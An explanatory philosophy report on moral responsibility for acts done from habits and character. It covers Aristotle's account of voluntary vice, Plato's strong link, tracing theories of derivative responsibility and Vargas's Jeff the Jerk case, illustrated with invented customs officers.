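# Responsibility for acts that flow from dispositions formed earlier

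## The question, the terms and three examples

Moral responsibility is the relation to an act or its results that makes a person a proper object of praise or blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes it from causal responsibility, since a small child can cause an explosion by flipping a switch without deserving blame. It also differs from responsibility as duty, such as a parent's responsibility to collect a child from school. The simplest cases are acts that someone thinks over and then chooses, but much of what people do flows from a disposition, meaning a standing tendency to notice, feel, judge or act in certain ways. Habits, character traits and values are all dispositions. They take years to form, partly through the person's own choices and partly through parents, teachers, commanders and circumstances. When someone acts from a disposition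 formed this way, what is the person responsible for? Philosophers have argued over this since Aristotle took it up in Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*.

Three invented customs officers, Ames, Boyd and Cole, illustrate the difficulty. On the same morning, each meets a traveller who has filled in a form wrongly and speaks the language badly. Each officer snaps at the traveller, tips the suitcase out on the counter, ignores the traveller's questions and leaves the traveller to repack while the queue looks on. The rules permit the search but do not call for conducting it this way. All three officers act without thinking. They are now equally quick to suspect people, unmoved by a stranger's embarrassment and content to be that way.

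Ames, Boyd and Cole became hard in different ways. Ames was mild when she joined the service, but she noticed that the hard officers got the promotions and set out to become one. She copied their tone, trained herself out of apologising and avoided colleagues who might have softened her. After a few years she no longer had to try. Boyd had no plan to become hard. He joined for a steady job, and the service trained him to be that way. Instructors made recruits repeat searches until they stopped looking at faces, and mocked anyone who said sorry. Cole's parents raised him to be hard. They treated kindness to strangers as a weakness and scolded him for days if he showed any. By the time he was old enough to ask whether he wanted to be like this, he was already hard and saw no reason to ask.

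People who ask whether such an officer is responsible may be asking about any of four things. The first is the act of emptying that suitcase in that way. The second is the disposition, since hardness looks like a fault in its own right, one that Ames, Boyd and Cole have even on their days off. The third is the earlier choices that helped form the disposition, such as Ames's decision to copy the hard officers or Boyd's decision not to quit in his second month of training. The fourth is how much of the blame belongs to the instructors and parents who shaped the officer.

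The answers to these questions can differ. Someone might blame Boyd for what he did at the desk but not for being the sort of man who does it. Ames's early choices might deserve blame even if she had spent her whole career in a back office and never met a traveller. Blaming the people who shaped the officers also doesn't have to reduce the officers' own blame. If two people push a car off a cliff together, each may deserve full blame for the wreck. Similarly, Cole's parents might deserve a great deal of blame without Cole deserving any less. Perhaps their part does reduce his blame, but showing that would take more than pointing out that they are also to blame.

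### Control, awareness and earlier choices

Philosophers usually require two conditions to be met before they count someone responsible for an act. The control condition requires that the person had the right kind of control over the act. The epistemic condition requires that she knew what she was doing or bringing about, or that others could reasonably expect her to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) links the control condition to the question of whether she was acting freely, and the epistemic condition to the question of whether she was aware of the act, its consequences and its moral significance.

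An example from the same entry shows what that awareness can involve. John presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse, unless the mistake was his fault. To be plainly to blame, it seems he must be aware of four things: that he is starting a treadmill with Mary on it, that doing so is wrong or at least has the features that make it wrong, that it may injure someone, and that he could do something else instead. Some philosophers dispute the last requirement. Philosophers also disagree about whether John must have such things consciously in mind as he presses the button, or whether it is enough that he believes them without thinking of them, or even that he could have realised them.

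That disagreement matters a good deal in the case of the customs officers. They all know that they are emptying a suitcase, but they may not all know that they are humiliating someone. Their disposition may be the reason, because hardness consists partly in not noticing such things. So a disposition can both lead to a bad act and remove some of the awareness on which blame for the act seems to depend.

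One long tradition equates control with the ability to do otherwise. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed a different account in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, a person controls an act in the relevant sense when the psychological process that led to it is the person's own and is responsive to reasons. Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise reasons, including moral ones, and to act on them. It comes in degrees, and Fischer and Ravizza require only a moderate amount. The process need not register every good reason, but it must show an understandable pattern, so that if one reason counts as sufficient, a stronger one does too.

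Suppose that if the traveller at Boyd's desk had clutched his chest, Boyd would have dropped the suitcase and called a doctor. Boyd's conduct would then be responsive to some reasons, even in the middle of an unthinking routine. He might still be unable to see why a stranger's embarrassment should matter. If so, he would have a gap in his moral competence, the ability to recognise moral considerations and respond to them. Many philosophers, though not all, treat this competence as a condition of responsibility.

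Someone may fail one of these conditions when acting but have met them earlier. The standard example is a drunk driver. In Fischer and Tognazzini's *Truth About Tracing* (2009), Dan gets drunk at a surprise party and drives home with reflexes so impaired that he runs over a pedestrian. At that moment he lacks whatever control responsibility requires. But he had control over whether to get drunk, and Fischer and Tognazzini hold him responsible for hitting the pedestrian because of that earlier control.

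The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* defines terms that cover Dan's case. A person is directly responsible for something when they meet all the conditions for responsibility at the time. They are derivatively responsible when they fail one or more of the conditions at the time but met them at some suitable earlier point. Tracing means following responsibility back to that point. Carolina Sartorio has stated the idea as a general principle: a person who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for another thing it causes, if the epistemic conditions hold.

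When an act flows from a disposition, the chain has an extra link. Ames's choices built up a disposition, which then produced the scene at the desk. Nobody becomes hard through a single decision, so if Ames is responsible for her hardness at all, it is presumably because of the many smaller things she did to acquire it. This took years, whereas Dan's story takes one evening, so it is harder to say what she could have foreseen and when. It is hard to find any early point at which Cole met the conditions.

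Derivative responsibility is relevant only when a person lacks enough control or awareness at the time of the act to be directly responsible for it. If all three officers had enough of both at the desk, they are directly responsible for what they did there, and nobody needs to examine their pasts to establish it. Much of the dispute about dispositions is over whether people who act from them had enough control and awareness when they acted.

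### Judging a person and making demands

Gary Watson argued in *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996), a reply to Susan Wolf, that "responsible" has two meanings, though this report has so far used only one. In *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), Wolf had criticised what she called Real Self theories, according to which people are responsible for behaviour that comes from their real selves. In these theories, behaviour comes from the real self when a person can govern her actions by her will, and her will by her values. Someone under hypnosis cannot do this, but Ames, Boyd and Cole would seem able to, since their conduct fits their values.

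Wolf objected that the theories leave out how the real self came about. She thought that tracing a bad act to a bad self is only a superficial way of blaming. Deeper blame passes judgement on the individual, and she thought it appropriate only if the individual was able to form values in the light of what is true and good.

Watson kept only part of this view. An act that flows from someone's values shows where that person stands, or their "fundamental evaluative orientation", as he put it. He argued that judging people on that basis is central to ethical life and far from superficial. He called this responsibility as attributability. An act is attributable to a person when it reveals something about their own values or character, so that it counts for or against them. But he agreed with Wolf that responsibility involves more than this. People also make demands on one another and respond adversely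 when others fail to meet them. A person is responsible in the sense of accountability when they are a fair target of those demands, and of the resentment, blame or punishment that may follow. In *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, Levy distinguishes the two by asking whether the act expresses who the person is and where she stands on questions of value, and whether it is fair to sanction her for it.

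Accountability raises a question of fairness that attributability does not. Cole is no worse off if a bystander correctly concludes that he is callous, but a reprimand or the traveller's open anger burdens him, and he could ask whether he ever had a reasonable chance to avoid it. Watson therefore thought that accountability might have conditions that attributability lacks, such as control. Fischer and Tognazzini, in *The Physiognomy of Responsibility* (2011), restate the distinction as one between being responsible and holding responsible. This wording is useful as long as one remembers that a person can be accountable for an act that nobody ever complains about. Other philosophers accept Watson's description of attributability but deny that accountability requires anything more. They think a person whose act shows ill will or contempt is already a fair target of blame.

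Robert Kane, who defends a free will that involves undetermined choices, distinguishes two dimensions of responsibility: responsibility for expressing one's will in action, and responsibility for having that will. By "will" he means, roughly, a person's character, motives and purposes. Watson's distinction concerns how others may respond to an act (by appraising the person, or by making demands and imposing sanctions), while Kane's concerns what the person is responsible for. Ames, Boyd and Cole all express their wills in what they do at their desks, without hindrance or regret. Their histories bear on whether they are responsible for having those wills. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kane holds that to be ultimately responsible for a choice, a person must be at least partly responsible, through earlier voluntary choices or actions, for the character and motives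 behind it.

Not everyone accepts the tie. Suppose that the officers, who by stipulation now share an outlook, are also alike in every other feature of their present condition. On a historical view, they could still differ in responsibility for the scene at the desk because of how they came to be as they are. On a present-state view they could not, since responsibility for an act depends only on the person's condition when acting. People who hold a present-state view can still say that Ames did something wrong years ago that Cole never did, but they will count it as a separate matter.

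Real histories are messy, so philosophers often test these views on invented ones. In a manipulation case, others change an existing person's values without consent, for instance through secret brain surgery. In a design case, others fix a person's values from the start of that person's existence. Boyd's training and Cole's childhood are milder and more familiar than either kind of case, and philosophers disagree about how close the resemblance is.

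### Two uses of "synchronic" and "diachronic"

The literature also uses the terms "synchronic" (roughly, "at one time") and "diachronic" (roughly, "across time"), which are easy to confuse because two philosophers use them for different things.

Carron (2019), in *Aristotle on Blaming Animals*, uses "synchronic" and "diachronic" for the source of a person's responsibility. As he reads Aristotle, synchronic responsibility comes from the voluntary act itself, while diachronic responsibility comes from a character that the person's own earlier acts helped to form. Khoury, in *Individual and Collective Responsibility*, uses the same words for the time at which someone ascribes the responsibility. For Khoury, synchronic responsibility is the extent to which the agent at time *t1* is responsible for an act at *t1*, and diachronic responsibility is the extent to which the agent at a later time *t2*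 is responsible for that act. He had introduced the distinction in *Synchronic and diachronic responsibility* (2012), where he argued that the two can differ in amount if the person's psychology changes between *t1* and *t2*.

Carron and Khoury would classify some questions differently. Suppose we ask whether Ames's years of practice make her more to blame, on the morning itself, for what she did to the traveller. Carron would call this a question about diachronic responsibility, because it concerns her part in forming her character. Khoury would call it a question about synchronic responsibility, because it concerns her blame at the time of the act, and he places the debate over whether responsibility is historical under that heading. Now suppose Ames is seventy, long retired, gentle with everyone and ashamed of how she used to behave. Khoury would class the question whether she is still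 to blame for that morning as one about diachronic responsibility. Carron's terms don't cover it, since time has passed but the source of her responsibility hasn't changed.

From here on, "synchronic" and "diachronic" describe the source of responsibility, as they do in Carron, though one term is slightly broader here. Synchronic responsibility rests on what the person is like and can do at the time of the act. Diachronic responsibility rests at least partly on the person's earlier part in forming the disposition behind the act. This report calls the subject of Khoury's question about the retired Ames "responsibility at a later time".

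## Aristotle: people are partly the makers of their characters

In Book III, chapter 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that people become just or unjust, moderate or self-indulgent, by repeatedly acting in those ways. Since these acts are voluntary, he concludes that the resulting characters are voluntary too. Virtues and vices are what translators usually call "states of character", and they are dispositions in the sense used here. The chapter is a few pages long and some of its arguments look invalid as they stand, so scholars still disagree about what he was trying to prove and against whom.

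Earlier in Book III, Aristotle says that an act is voluntary when it originates in the person and the person knows the particular circumstances. Someone carried off by a gale does not move voluntarily, and a fencer who doesn't know that the button has come off her sword does not voluntarily wound her friend. But Aristotle thinks that all wicked people are ignorant of how they ought to behave, and that they are to blame for this ignorance. He would not have excused Ames, Boyd or Cole for failing to see that humiliating a stranger is wrong. He therefore needed to explain why they are any more to blame for their ignorance than the fencer is for hers, and Ott, in *Aristotle and Plato on Character*, reads chapter 5 as his attempt to do so.

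### The careless man and the thrown stone

Aristotle's discussion of character starts with people who are responsible for their own ignorance. He notes that lawmakers doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, because the offender could have stayed sober. They also punished people for not knowing laws that they ought to have known and could easily have learned, since such people could have taken care. But perhaps a man is simply not the kind to take care, and then it seems irrelevant to tell him that he could have.

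Aristotle answers that the man made himself careless by living slackly, just as other people make themselves unjust by cheating or self-indulgent by spending their time drinking. People form their characters through constant practice, as they do when training for a contest. He thinks only a "thoroughly senseless" person could fail to know this. So a man who knowingly does the things that will make him unjust can't complain afterwards that he never wished to be unjust.

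Aristotle argues that repeated acts of one kind produce the matching disposition, and that every adult with any sense knows this. Someone who voluntarily acts in that way, knowing where it leads, therefore acquires the disposition voluntarily. The disposition still counts as voluntary when he can no longer get rid of it by wanting to. Aristotle gives the example of a man who ignored his doctors, lived without restraint and fell ill. He could have stayed well, but now he can't recover at will, just as someone can't call back a stone after throwing it. Bobzien (2014), in *Choice and Moral Responsibility in Nicomachean Ethics iii 1-5*, points out that it would be absurd if people were not responsible for what they can no longer undo, because then nobody could blame a murderer who was unable to bring the victim back to life.

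Aristotle finds the same pattern in bodily faults. People pity a man who is blind from birth, or from illness or a blow, but everyone would blame a man who went blind from drinking. People blame only the bodily faults that were in someone's power, so Aristotle infers that the faults of character they blame must be in people's power too. This analogy is weaker support than the four steps, because Plato would have replied that people are wrong to blame the vicious.

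Near the end of the chapter, Aristotle admits that people control their dispositions less fully than their acts. A person who knows the circumstances controls an act from start to finish, but she controls only the beginning of a disposition, because it grows too gradually for her to follow, as an illness does. Ames could have known that copying the hard officers would harden her, even if she could never have said in which month she stopped being mild.

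### How the good appears

Aristotle then considers a deeper objection. Everyone pursues what seems good to them, but what seems good depends on a person's character, and nobody controls how things seem to them. To Cole, treating strangers harshly seems like doing the job properly. If he can't help seeing it that way, it is hard to see how he could be responsible for treating them harshly.

Aristotle replies with a dilemma. If people are somehow responsible for their states of character, they are also somehow responsible for how the good appears to them. If they are not, then nobody is responsible for doing wrong, and aiming at the right things depends on being born with a kind of moral eyesight. But then good people are good by the same luck, and virtue is no more voluntary than vice. Aristotle holds that the virtues are voluntary, since we are "somehow partly responsible" for our states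 of character, and concludes that the vices are voluntary too.

This argument works against someone who gives good people credit for their characters while excusing bad people for theirs. It does little against someone who says that neither virtue nor vice is voluntary. Grgić (2017), in *Aristotle on Co-causes of One's Dispositions*, thinks Aristotle meant to answer this more thorough opponent too, because Aristotle himself accepts that people pursue what seems good to them and that their characters determine what seems good. In Grgić's reconstruction, people who act for the sake of a goal maintain both their attachment to the goal and their disposition. A careless man finds a careless life attractive partly because he goes on living one. That is plausible about adults, but it doesn't explain what first made such a life attractive to him.

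### Plato's *Laws* and the strong link

Plato held that nobody is wicked willingly. In the *Laws*, his main speaker, the Athenian Stranger, argues that no one would knowingly accept the worst of evils into his own soul, so an unjust man deserves pity as much as any other sufferer. In the *Timaeus*, Plato attributes vice to bad bodily constitution and bad education, and says that educators are more to blame than their pupils. Kamtekar (2019), in *Aristotle contra Plato on the Voluntariness of Vice*, takes this view to be Aristotle's target, and Ott agrees.

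The Stranger adds that a man who is unjust against his will must also act unjustly against his will. He imagines someone objecting that people may be unjust unwillingly and still commit unjust acts voluntarily, but rejects this. Natali (2025), in *From Guilt to Responsibility*, thinks the objection reflects a real debate in Plato's Academy to which Aristotle was also contributing.

The Stranger's inference assumes what Ott calls the strong link thesis, that an act that flows from a state of character is voluntary if and only if the state itself is voluntary. Plato used it to infer that wrongdoing is involuntary because vice is. Ott argues that Aristotle shared the assumption but reasoned in the other direction, concluding that since people plainly do some of these acts voluntarily, the characters they act from must be voluntary too.

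Ott's evidence is that several of Aristotle's arguments fail without the thesis. Aristotle opens the chapter by observing that exercising the virtues involves choice and is voluntary, and he concludes that virtue is in our power. Strictly, it follows only that virtuous *acts* are in our power, and the strong link would fill the gap. In his reply to the careless man, Aristotle could have said that even a careless man can take care on a given occasion. Instead he went back to how the man became careless, which makes sense if blame for the act depends on blame for the disposition.

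Other scholars dispute this evidence. Bobzien thinks that in the opening argument "being good" means being good in what one does, as in "you were bad, you lied to me". On this reading, the argument isn't about dispositions and has no gap to fill. Aristotle's remark that otherwise "no one is responsible for his own evildoing" also seems to presuppose the strong link, but the manuscripts differ here. Susan Sauvé Meyer adopts a variant that begins "if no one is responsible", which makes the remark a supposition that no longer implies the link. Grgić keeps the usual text, but he too denies that Aristotle made responsibility for acts depend on responsibility for dispositions.

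Jean Roberts raised a different difficulty, which Ott discusses. If the strong link holds, adolescents' acts are more directly voluntary than mature adults' acts, because adolescents have no settled character for their acts to depend on. Ott accepts that when someone acts from a settled character, the alternative that matters lies in the past, when the person could have developed a different character. But this is hard to square with Aristotle's statement that people control their acts from beginning to end. In the same passage he contrasts acts with dispositions, and he makes no exception for people whose characters are already fixed. The example of the careless man may show only that Aristotle looked to the past when someone acted in ignorance, not that he did so for every act that flows from character.

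### Direct and indirect voluntary acts

Carron also thinks that settled character threatens a person's control, so he divides voluntary acts into direct and indirect ones. A direct voluntary act originates in the person, who controls it and knows the particular circumstances. An indirect voluntary act comes from a character so settled that the person can no longer control the acts it produces. Carron calls such acts psychologically compelled, but the person is still responsible for them because her own direct voluntary acts helped to form the character. Her responsibility is derivative, and modern philosophers would explain it by tracing it to those earlier acts.

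A person can be responsible for indirect voluntary acts only if she is capable of *prohairesis*, Aristotle's term for rational choice that follows deliberation. Carron holds that nobody can have a virtue or vice without this capacity, and that only adults know that their repeated acts shape their characters. Children and animals lack the capacity, but they move themselves, control what they do and notice their particular circumstances. Aristotle says that they share in the voluntary and that people praise and blame voluntary acts. Carron concludes that a child who hits her brother, or a dog that bites in anger, is responsible for the act but not for a character behind it. Children and animals therefore have only synchronic responsibility, while adults can also have diachronic responsibility.

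Many scholars don't go this far. Martha Nussbaum thinks praise and blame are appropriate for children because they help form the child's capacities, but she doesn't extend them to animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* attributes to Aristotle the view that only creatures capable of deliberate choice are accountable for what they do. Bobzien suggests that when Aristotle links praise and blame to the voluntary, he may simply be describing what people do. They praise a runner for winning and blame a slave for breaking a pot, and neither response need be moral. The wording of Book III supports Carron, but if Bobzien is right, it doesn't settle whether a dog can deserve blame in the sense a customs officer can.

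The transition from childhood to adulthood also raises a difficulty. A child's acts, unlike an animal's, build a character. Carron accepts that people form many of their traits by what they do before they can deliberate, and that as adults they are responsible for what they do from those traits.

### Upbringing

Some of Aristotle's own remarks make it hard to accept that people are partly the makers of their characters. In Book II he writes that the habits people form from their earliest youth make "all the difference". In Book X he adds that it is difficult or impossible to argue people out of what has long been part of their characters. Parents and teachers choose most of those early habits. If Cole's parents made all the difference, it is not obvious what Cole could be responsible for.

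Ott reports that Meyer solves this problem by qualifying the responsibility. If people's upbringing has taught them which sorts of acts are good and which are bad, it is up to them which sort they make a habit of. Those who had less influence over how they turned out are less responsible for it. Boyd presumably learned ordinary decency before he joined the service, so he meets Meyer's condition, but Cole may not.

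Ott thinks that Aristotle held people fully responsible for their characters. The Greek word behind "partly responsible" is *sunaitios*, which can also mean "co-cause", and Ott thinks a person can be fully responsible for a character that her parents helped to cause. He imagines a man who runs in front of the targets at a shooting display and is shot dead. The man didn't fire the rifle, but he is fully responsible for his death. Ott also notes that Aristotle classes some acts as partly voluntary, such as throwing cargo overboard in a storm, but never calls a character partly voluntary.

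Lucius, however, knew that people were shooting. According to Ott, responsibility for character also requires knowledge. People must know that what they do repeatedly will shape them. A six-year-old whose parents scold him for being kind to a stranger doesn't know this. Ott allows that there may be exceptions of this sort, but on his reading they create a problem. If Cole's hardness is involuntary and the strong link holds, then Plato was right about him, and what he did with the suitcase was involuntary too.

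Aristotle could reply that Cole's habits kept forming after he grew up. Sanderse (2023) points to a remark in the *Ethics* that people must "confirm their habit, when they are grown up", which suggests that habituation continues throughout life. Cole has had years of adult practice at being hard. But adults don't all have the same opportunity to shape their habits. A young woman with a good upbringing can keep up her good habits or let them go, and she knows what she would be losing. Cole has no comparable reason to change, since being hard looks right to him.

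Jay Elliott, in *Aristotle on the Voluntariness of Vice*, argues that there is no contradiction, because upbringing and voluntariness both depend on practice. Parents shape a child's character by getting the child to do things, and it is the child who does them. This explains how Aristotle could hold both views and see no conflict between them. It helps less in deciding how much blame Cole deserves, because a child can do something himself without being able to know how it will shape his character.

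It also matters whether people like Cole can still change. Aristotle says in Book III that it is no longer possible for the unjust not to be unjust, but Natali cites a more hopeful passage in the *Categories*. There Aristotle says that a bad man who is led into better ways of living and talking would make at least a little progress, and might change completely given enough time. This supports Natali's claim that character doesn't fix conduct permanently. But the man improves because someone else leads him, so the passage is poor evidence that he could have started to change by himself.

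### Whether the makers of character need free choices

Libertarians about free will hold that responsibility requires choices that earlier causes do not determine, while compatibilists hold that people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Scholars have read Aristotle both ways. According to Sim's *Commentary on Elliott*, Elliott objects that the libertarian reading stresses mature people's freedom to reform themselves and neglects their upbringing. Compatibilist readers take upbringing into account. They count acts as voluntary because people do them from their own beliefs and desires, wherever those came from. Elliott thinks that neither reading removes the apparent contradiction.

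The libertarian reading relies heavily on Aristotle's claim that where it is up to us to act, it is also up to us not to act. Natali, who leans towards this reading, points out that Aristotle recognised several kinds of cause. The goal for which someone acts is a cause of the act, but it doesn't force the person to act. The person initiates the act and could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says only that Aristotle's theory is compatible with compatibilism, because he never formulated the thesis that prior causes determine everything. He also seems not to have noticed that the early acts that form a character might themselves come from still earlier states.

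In Grgić's view, a person's acts are one cause of her disposition and the goal she pursues is the other, so "co-cause" has nothing to do with this debate or with dividing responsibility between people and their parents. Elsewhere Aristotle uses the word for something without which a good can't come about, as when someone has to take medicine to get well, and Grgić thinks acts are necessary for a disposition in a similar way. A healthy woman is healthy because she exercises and eats well, but a full explanation would also include health as her goal in doing these things. If Grgić is right, "partly" doesn't mean that people are less responsible for their characters because others share the responsibility. Ott reaches the same conclusion but still counts educators among the causes.

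Bobzien's account does not require free decisions. On her reading, an act is up to a person when it comes about through the person's own goals, deliberation and choice, whether or not earlier causes determined them. She cites Aristotle's completely virtuous person, who has no conflicting desires and so could choose only the noble act. Aristotle praises such people without hesitation. By the same reasoning, she holds that a vicious person acts voluntarily because the act meets the ordinary conditions when he does it. He could once have avoided becoming vicious, but that is irrelevant to his blame for the act. If she is right, Cole's childhood bears on whether he is to blame for being hard, but not on whether he is to blame for emptying the suitcase.

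## Tracing: responsibility carried forward from an earlier choice

Suppose Ames has become so callous that, by the morning she meets the traveller, she no longer sees a stranger's humiliation as a reason to stop. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, she may lack the control over her conduct that responsibility requires. They could still hold her responsible by tracing, because their theory includes a principle for people who cause their own incapacity.

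Fischer and Ravizza say that a person can be responsible for an act even if it comes from a psychological process that does not respond to reasons. This requires that an earlier act of hers, which came from a process that did respond to reasons, led to the later one. It must also be reasonable to expect her to have known, when she acted earlier, that doing so would or might lead her to act from a process that does not respond to reasons. Agule (2016) quotes this principle in *Resisting Tracing's Siren Song*.

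Their example is Max, a drunk driver much like Dan, who kills a child in a crosswalk. While he was drinking (T1), he could still respond to reasons, and he could have known what so much alcohol might lead him to do. By the time he drives (T2), he is barely aware of his surroundings and has no control.

Tracing requires foresight as well as control at T1. In *More Trouble with Tracing*, Shabo (2014) imagines a driver whose iced tea someone has secretly spiked. He drank the tea freely and drives as badly as Max, but nobody would blame him, because he had no way of knowing what the tea would do. The Supreme Court of Minnesota reasoned similarly about a hit-and-run driver who said his prescribed medicine had incapacitated him. As Agule describes the ruling, the driver had a defence if the medicine made him temporarily insane and he neither knew nor had good reason to know that it would.

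Max's case needs care because, as Agule points out, foreseeing that you will be too drunk to drive safely is not the same as foreseeing that you will try to drive. Agule also cites Douglas Husak's observation that drink often impairs people's capacity to reason but rarely destroys it. Most real drunk drivers therefore keep some control and bear some direct blame. Max has no control, but people may be thinking of these drivers when they judge him.

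Flummer reports in *In Defense of Tracing* that Fischer and Ravizza took such cases as part of the reason to think that moral responsibility is essentially historical. Only Max is to blame, even though he and the driver with the spiked tea could be in exactly the same condition at the wheel.

### From one evening to many years

Philosophers also use tracing for acts that flow from character. When Martin Luther refused to recant, he is supposed to have said that he could do no other. Daniel Dennett remarked that Luther was not trying to avoid responsibility, even if his conscience left him no choice. Kane replied, in a passage that Timpe quotes in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, that if Luther couldn't help taking his stand, he was accountable for it only if his own earlier choices and actions had made him that sort of man, and only if he could have avoided at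 least some of them. Kane is a libertarian, while Fischer and Ravizza think that responsibility is compatible with determinism, so philosophers on both sides of the free will debate rely on tracing.

Ames hardened through so many small acts that one more apology in her first winter would probably have changed nothing. Many of the things that hardened her were omissions, such as never asking a colleague whether she had gone too far. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, allow a trace to end in an omission as well as in a choice. This helps, but it also adds more points at which a trace might end.

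The gap between T1 and T2 is also much longer in Ames's case. Max had perhaps an hour between losing his judgement and getting into the car. Ames had hundreds of mornings on which she could have changed course, so she had a far better opportunity to avoid what happened. But those mornings also make it less clear that her original decision to copy the hard officers explains the scene at the desk. Her control also faded slowly, so some of the acts that hardened her came after she had begun to lose it.

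The effects of copying a colleague's tone are also harder to foresee than those of drinking. People know what drink does, and it takes effect within hours. The effect of copying a colleague's tone depends on who a person's friends are, what wins promotion and how long she stays. Ames may well have known, as Aristotle thought any sensible adult would, that treating people harshly makes a person harsh, but it doesn't follow that she could have foreseen emptying this suitcase.

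### Jeff the Jerk

In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), Vargas argued that this lack of foresight creates a problem for theories that rely on tracing. Fischer and Tognazzini quote his four cases at length and treat Jeff the Jerk as the most plausible. Jeff is a middle manager who has to lay off a group of long-standing employees. He is rude, ignores other people's feelings and never reflects on it. When people react badly to him, he attributes it to some fault in them. He lays off the employees in his usual manner.

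At fifteen, Jeff decided to become a jerk because he believed that only jerks had any success with girls. He worried at first about what his friends would say, but he went ahead. His parents put his rudeness down to his age, girls began to notice him, and within a school year he was no longer pretending. It never occurred to him that he might one day fire people cruelly, and nobody could reasonably have expected him to foresee it.

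Vargas expects readers to accept three claims about Jeff: that he is responsible for how he dismissed the employees, that he lacked the necessary control when he did it because of the character he had by then, and that he could not reasonably have foreseen it at any suitable earlier time. If Jeff is responsible despite lacking control, his responsibility must trace back to some earlier time. But Vargas assumes that people are responsible for an outcome only if they could reasonably have foreseen it at a suitable earlier time, so the three claims can't all be true.

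Fischer and Tognazzini take a suitable time to be one at which Jeff could both foresee the outcome and control whether it came about. Five minutes before the meeting, he could easily foresee how he would behave, but his character had long been set. At fifteen, he could still have decided against becoming a jerk, but he couldn't foresee the meeting. Jeff's foresight improves and his control declines as he gets older, and the case works only if he never had both at the same time. But he may have had both at twenty-five, in his first job managing people. He could have guessed then that managers sometimes have to dismiss someone, and he may still have been able to change.

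Vargas saw three possible responses. Philosophers could abandon or refine tracing, revise the epistemic condition, or excuse Jeff and accept that people are responsible less often than is generally supposed. All three have drawbacks. Without tracing, it is hard to explain why Max is to blame for what he did while driving, though some philosophers think it is enough to blame him for getting drunk. If the epistemic condition is too weak, the driver with the spiked tea will also be to blame. How many people would be excused along with Jeff depends on how many are as badly impaired as he is supposed to be. Shabo accepts that there may be few, but thinks the reasons for blaming them are strong enough for the problem to matter anyway. Murray, in *The Place of the Trace*, mentions a further option, which is to base responsibility on the objectionable attitudes people show when they act, rather than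 on control.

Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that Jeff lacks control. A person can act without reflection and still have control, because a habit can respond to reasons, as Boyd's would if the traveller clutched his chest. People also blame jerks partly because they assume that a jerk could behave better. Another of Vargas's characters, Britney, has a past that strongly disposes her to marry a professional dancer, and when one proposes she accepts without a thought. Fischer and Tognazzini argue that she isn't responsible for accepting if she literally couldn't have refused, and that if she could have, there is no need to trace her responsibility to her past.

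The same dilemma threatens Jeff's story. Shabo therefore suggests treating him as ethically disabled, meaning that he can no longer appreciate a broad range of moral reasons. Jonathan Jacobs has argued that people can become ethically disabled through their own voluntary conduct. With this change, Jeff's case survives the objection better than Britney's. Britney's irresistible urge to marry a dancer seems to excuse her because she did nothing wrong in acquiring it, whereas Jeff spent a year practising being unpleasant to people.

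### How much Jeff had to foresee

In their main reply, Fischer and Tognazzini grant that Jeff lacked control when he dismissed the employees, but argue that he could have foreseen the outcome if one describes it broadly enough. They offer three descriptions:

- Jeff fires those particular employees, on that exact day and in that exact manner.
- Jeff's jerky character leads him to fire some employees despicably, at some company, at some time.
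- Jeff's jerky character leads him to treat some people poorly at some time.

The fifteen-year-old could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people poorly, and Fischer and Tognazzini think that is enough. No one his age could foresee the exact firing, and it would be too much to expect him to foresee firing anyone. People apply the same standard to drinkers, who can be to blame for what they do after getting drunk even if they didn't know which stupid thing it would be.

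Vargas anticipates this reply and suggests changing the story so that Jeff thinks of himself only as becoming cool. Fischer and Tognazzini answer that the change makes no difference, because being cool in this way still involves treating people badly and Jeff should have expected that it might.

People blame Jeff for what he did to those particular employees, and Shabo explains how this blame could be justified even if Jeff could foresee only something less specific. Jeff could foresee that he would do something that fitted the broad description, and he is to blame for the particular act that fitted it. Similarly, a drunk driver who gives a woman whiplash is to blame for her injury, even if he could foresee only that he might have some accident.

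But an outcome can be described so broadly that anyone could foresee it. Anyone can foresee, for example, that they will some day offend somebody without meaning to. Fischer and Tognazzini accept in a note that their approach may make people responsible for such offences, but add that a person can be responsible for an offence without being blameworthy for it. They don't say how much foresight blameworthiness requires, which leaves much of the dispute about Jeff unresolved, since it is largely about whether to blame him.

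A person can be responsible for an outcome under a narrow description but not under a broad one. In *The Inevitable*, Fischer and Ravizza (1992) imagine that Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington. Joan can't stop it, but she deflects it to a less populated part of the city. They hold that Joan may be responsible for the missile hitting that part of Washington, but not for it hitting Washington at all.

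The example concerns responsibility for consequences, but a similar point applies to foresight. A description is too coarse if the person could have foreseen just as well that it would come true whichever way he chose. Whatever Jeff decided at fifteen, he could have foreseen that he would sometimes treat people poorly, since even a kind boy grows up to do that. Fischer and Tognazzini's broadest description avoids this problem only because it mentions his jerky character, which he would not have had without the decision.

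Besides passing that test, the description has to preserve roughly what kind of wrong Jeff did and how serious it was. Suppose his character had led him to step over a collapsed employee, who then died. He would have treated someone poorly because he was a jerk, but he could have foreseen that without foreseeing a death. The firing passes this second test too, because it is the same rudeness in a setting where it hurts more.

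Michael McKenna gives a harder example, which Fischer and Tognazzini also quote. A boy deliberately makes himself aggressive and thick-skinned to survive in his football team's locker room, and years later he is cold and distant with his own children. Fischer and Tognazzini think their treatment of Jeff covers this case as well. But the boy was preparing himself for rough treatment by other boys, and only an unusually perceptive boy would have connected that with fatherhood. Ames is much closer to Jeff, because the harshness towards travellers that she developed was what she had copied from other officers.

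### Likelihood, gravity and indifference

Another of Vargas's characters, Ruben, comes home from a football game after a few beers, throws his four-year-old niece in the air as he always does, and fails to catch her. Fischer and Tognazzini trace his responsibility to the throw, because he could have foreseen that he might drop her. They add that "might" has to mean more than bare possibility, but they don't say how much more.

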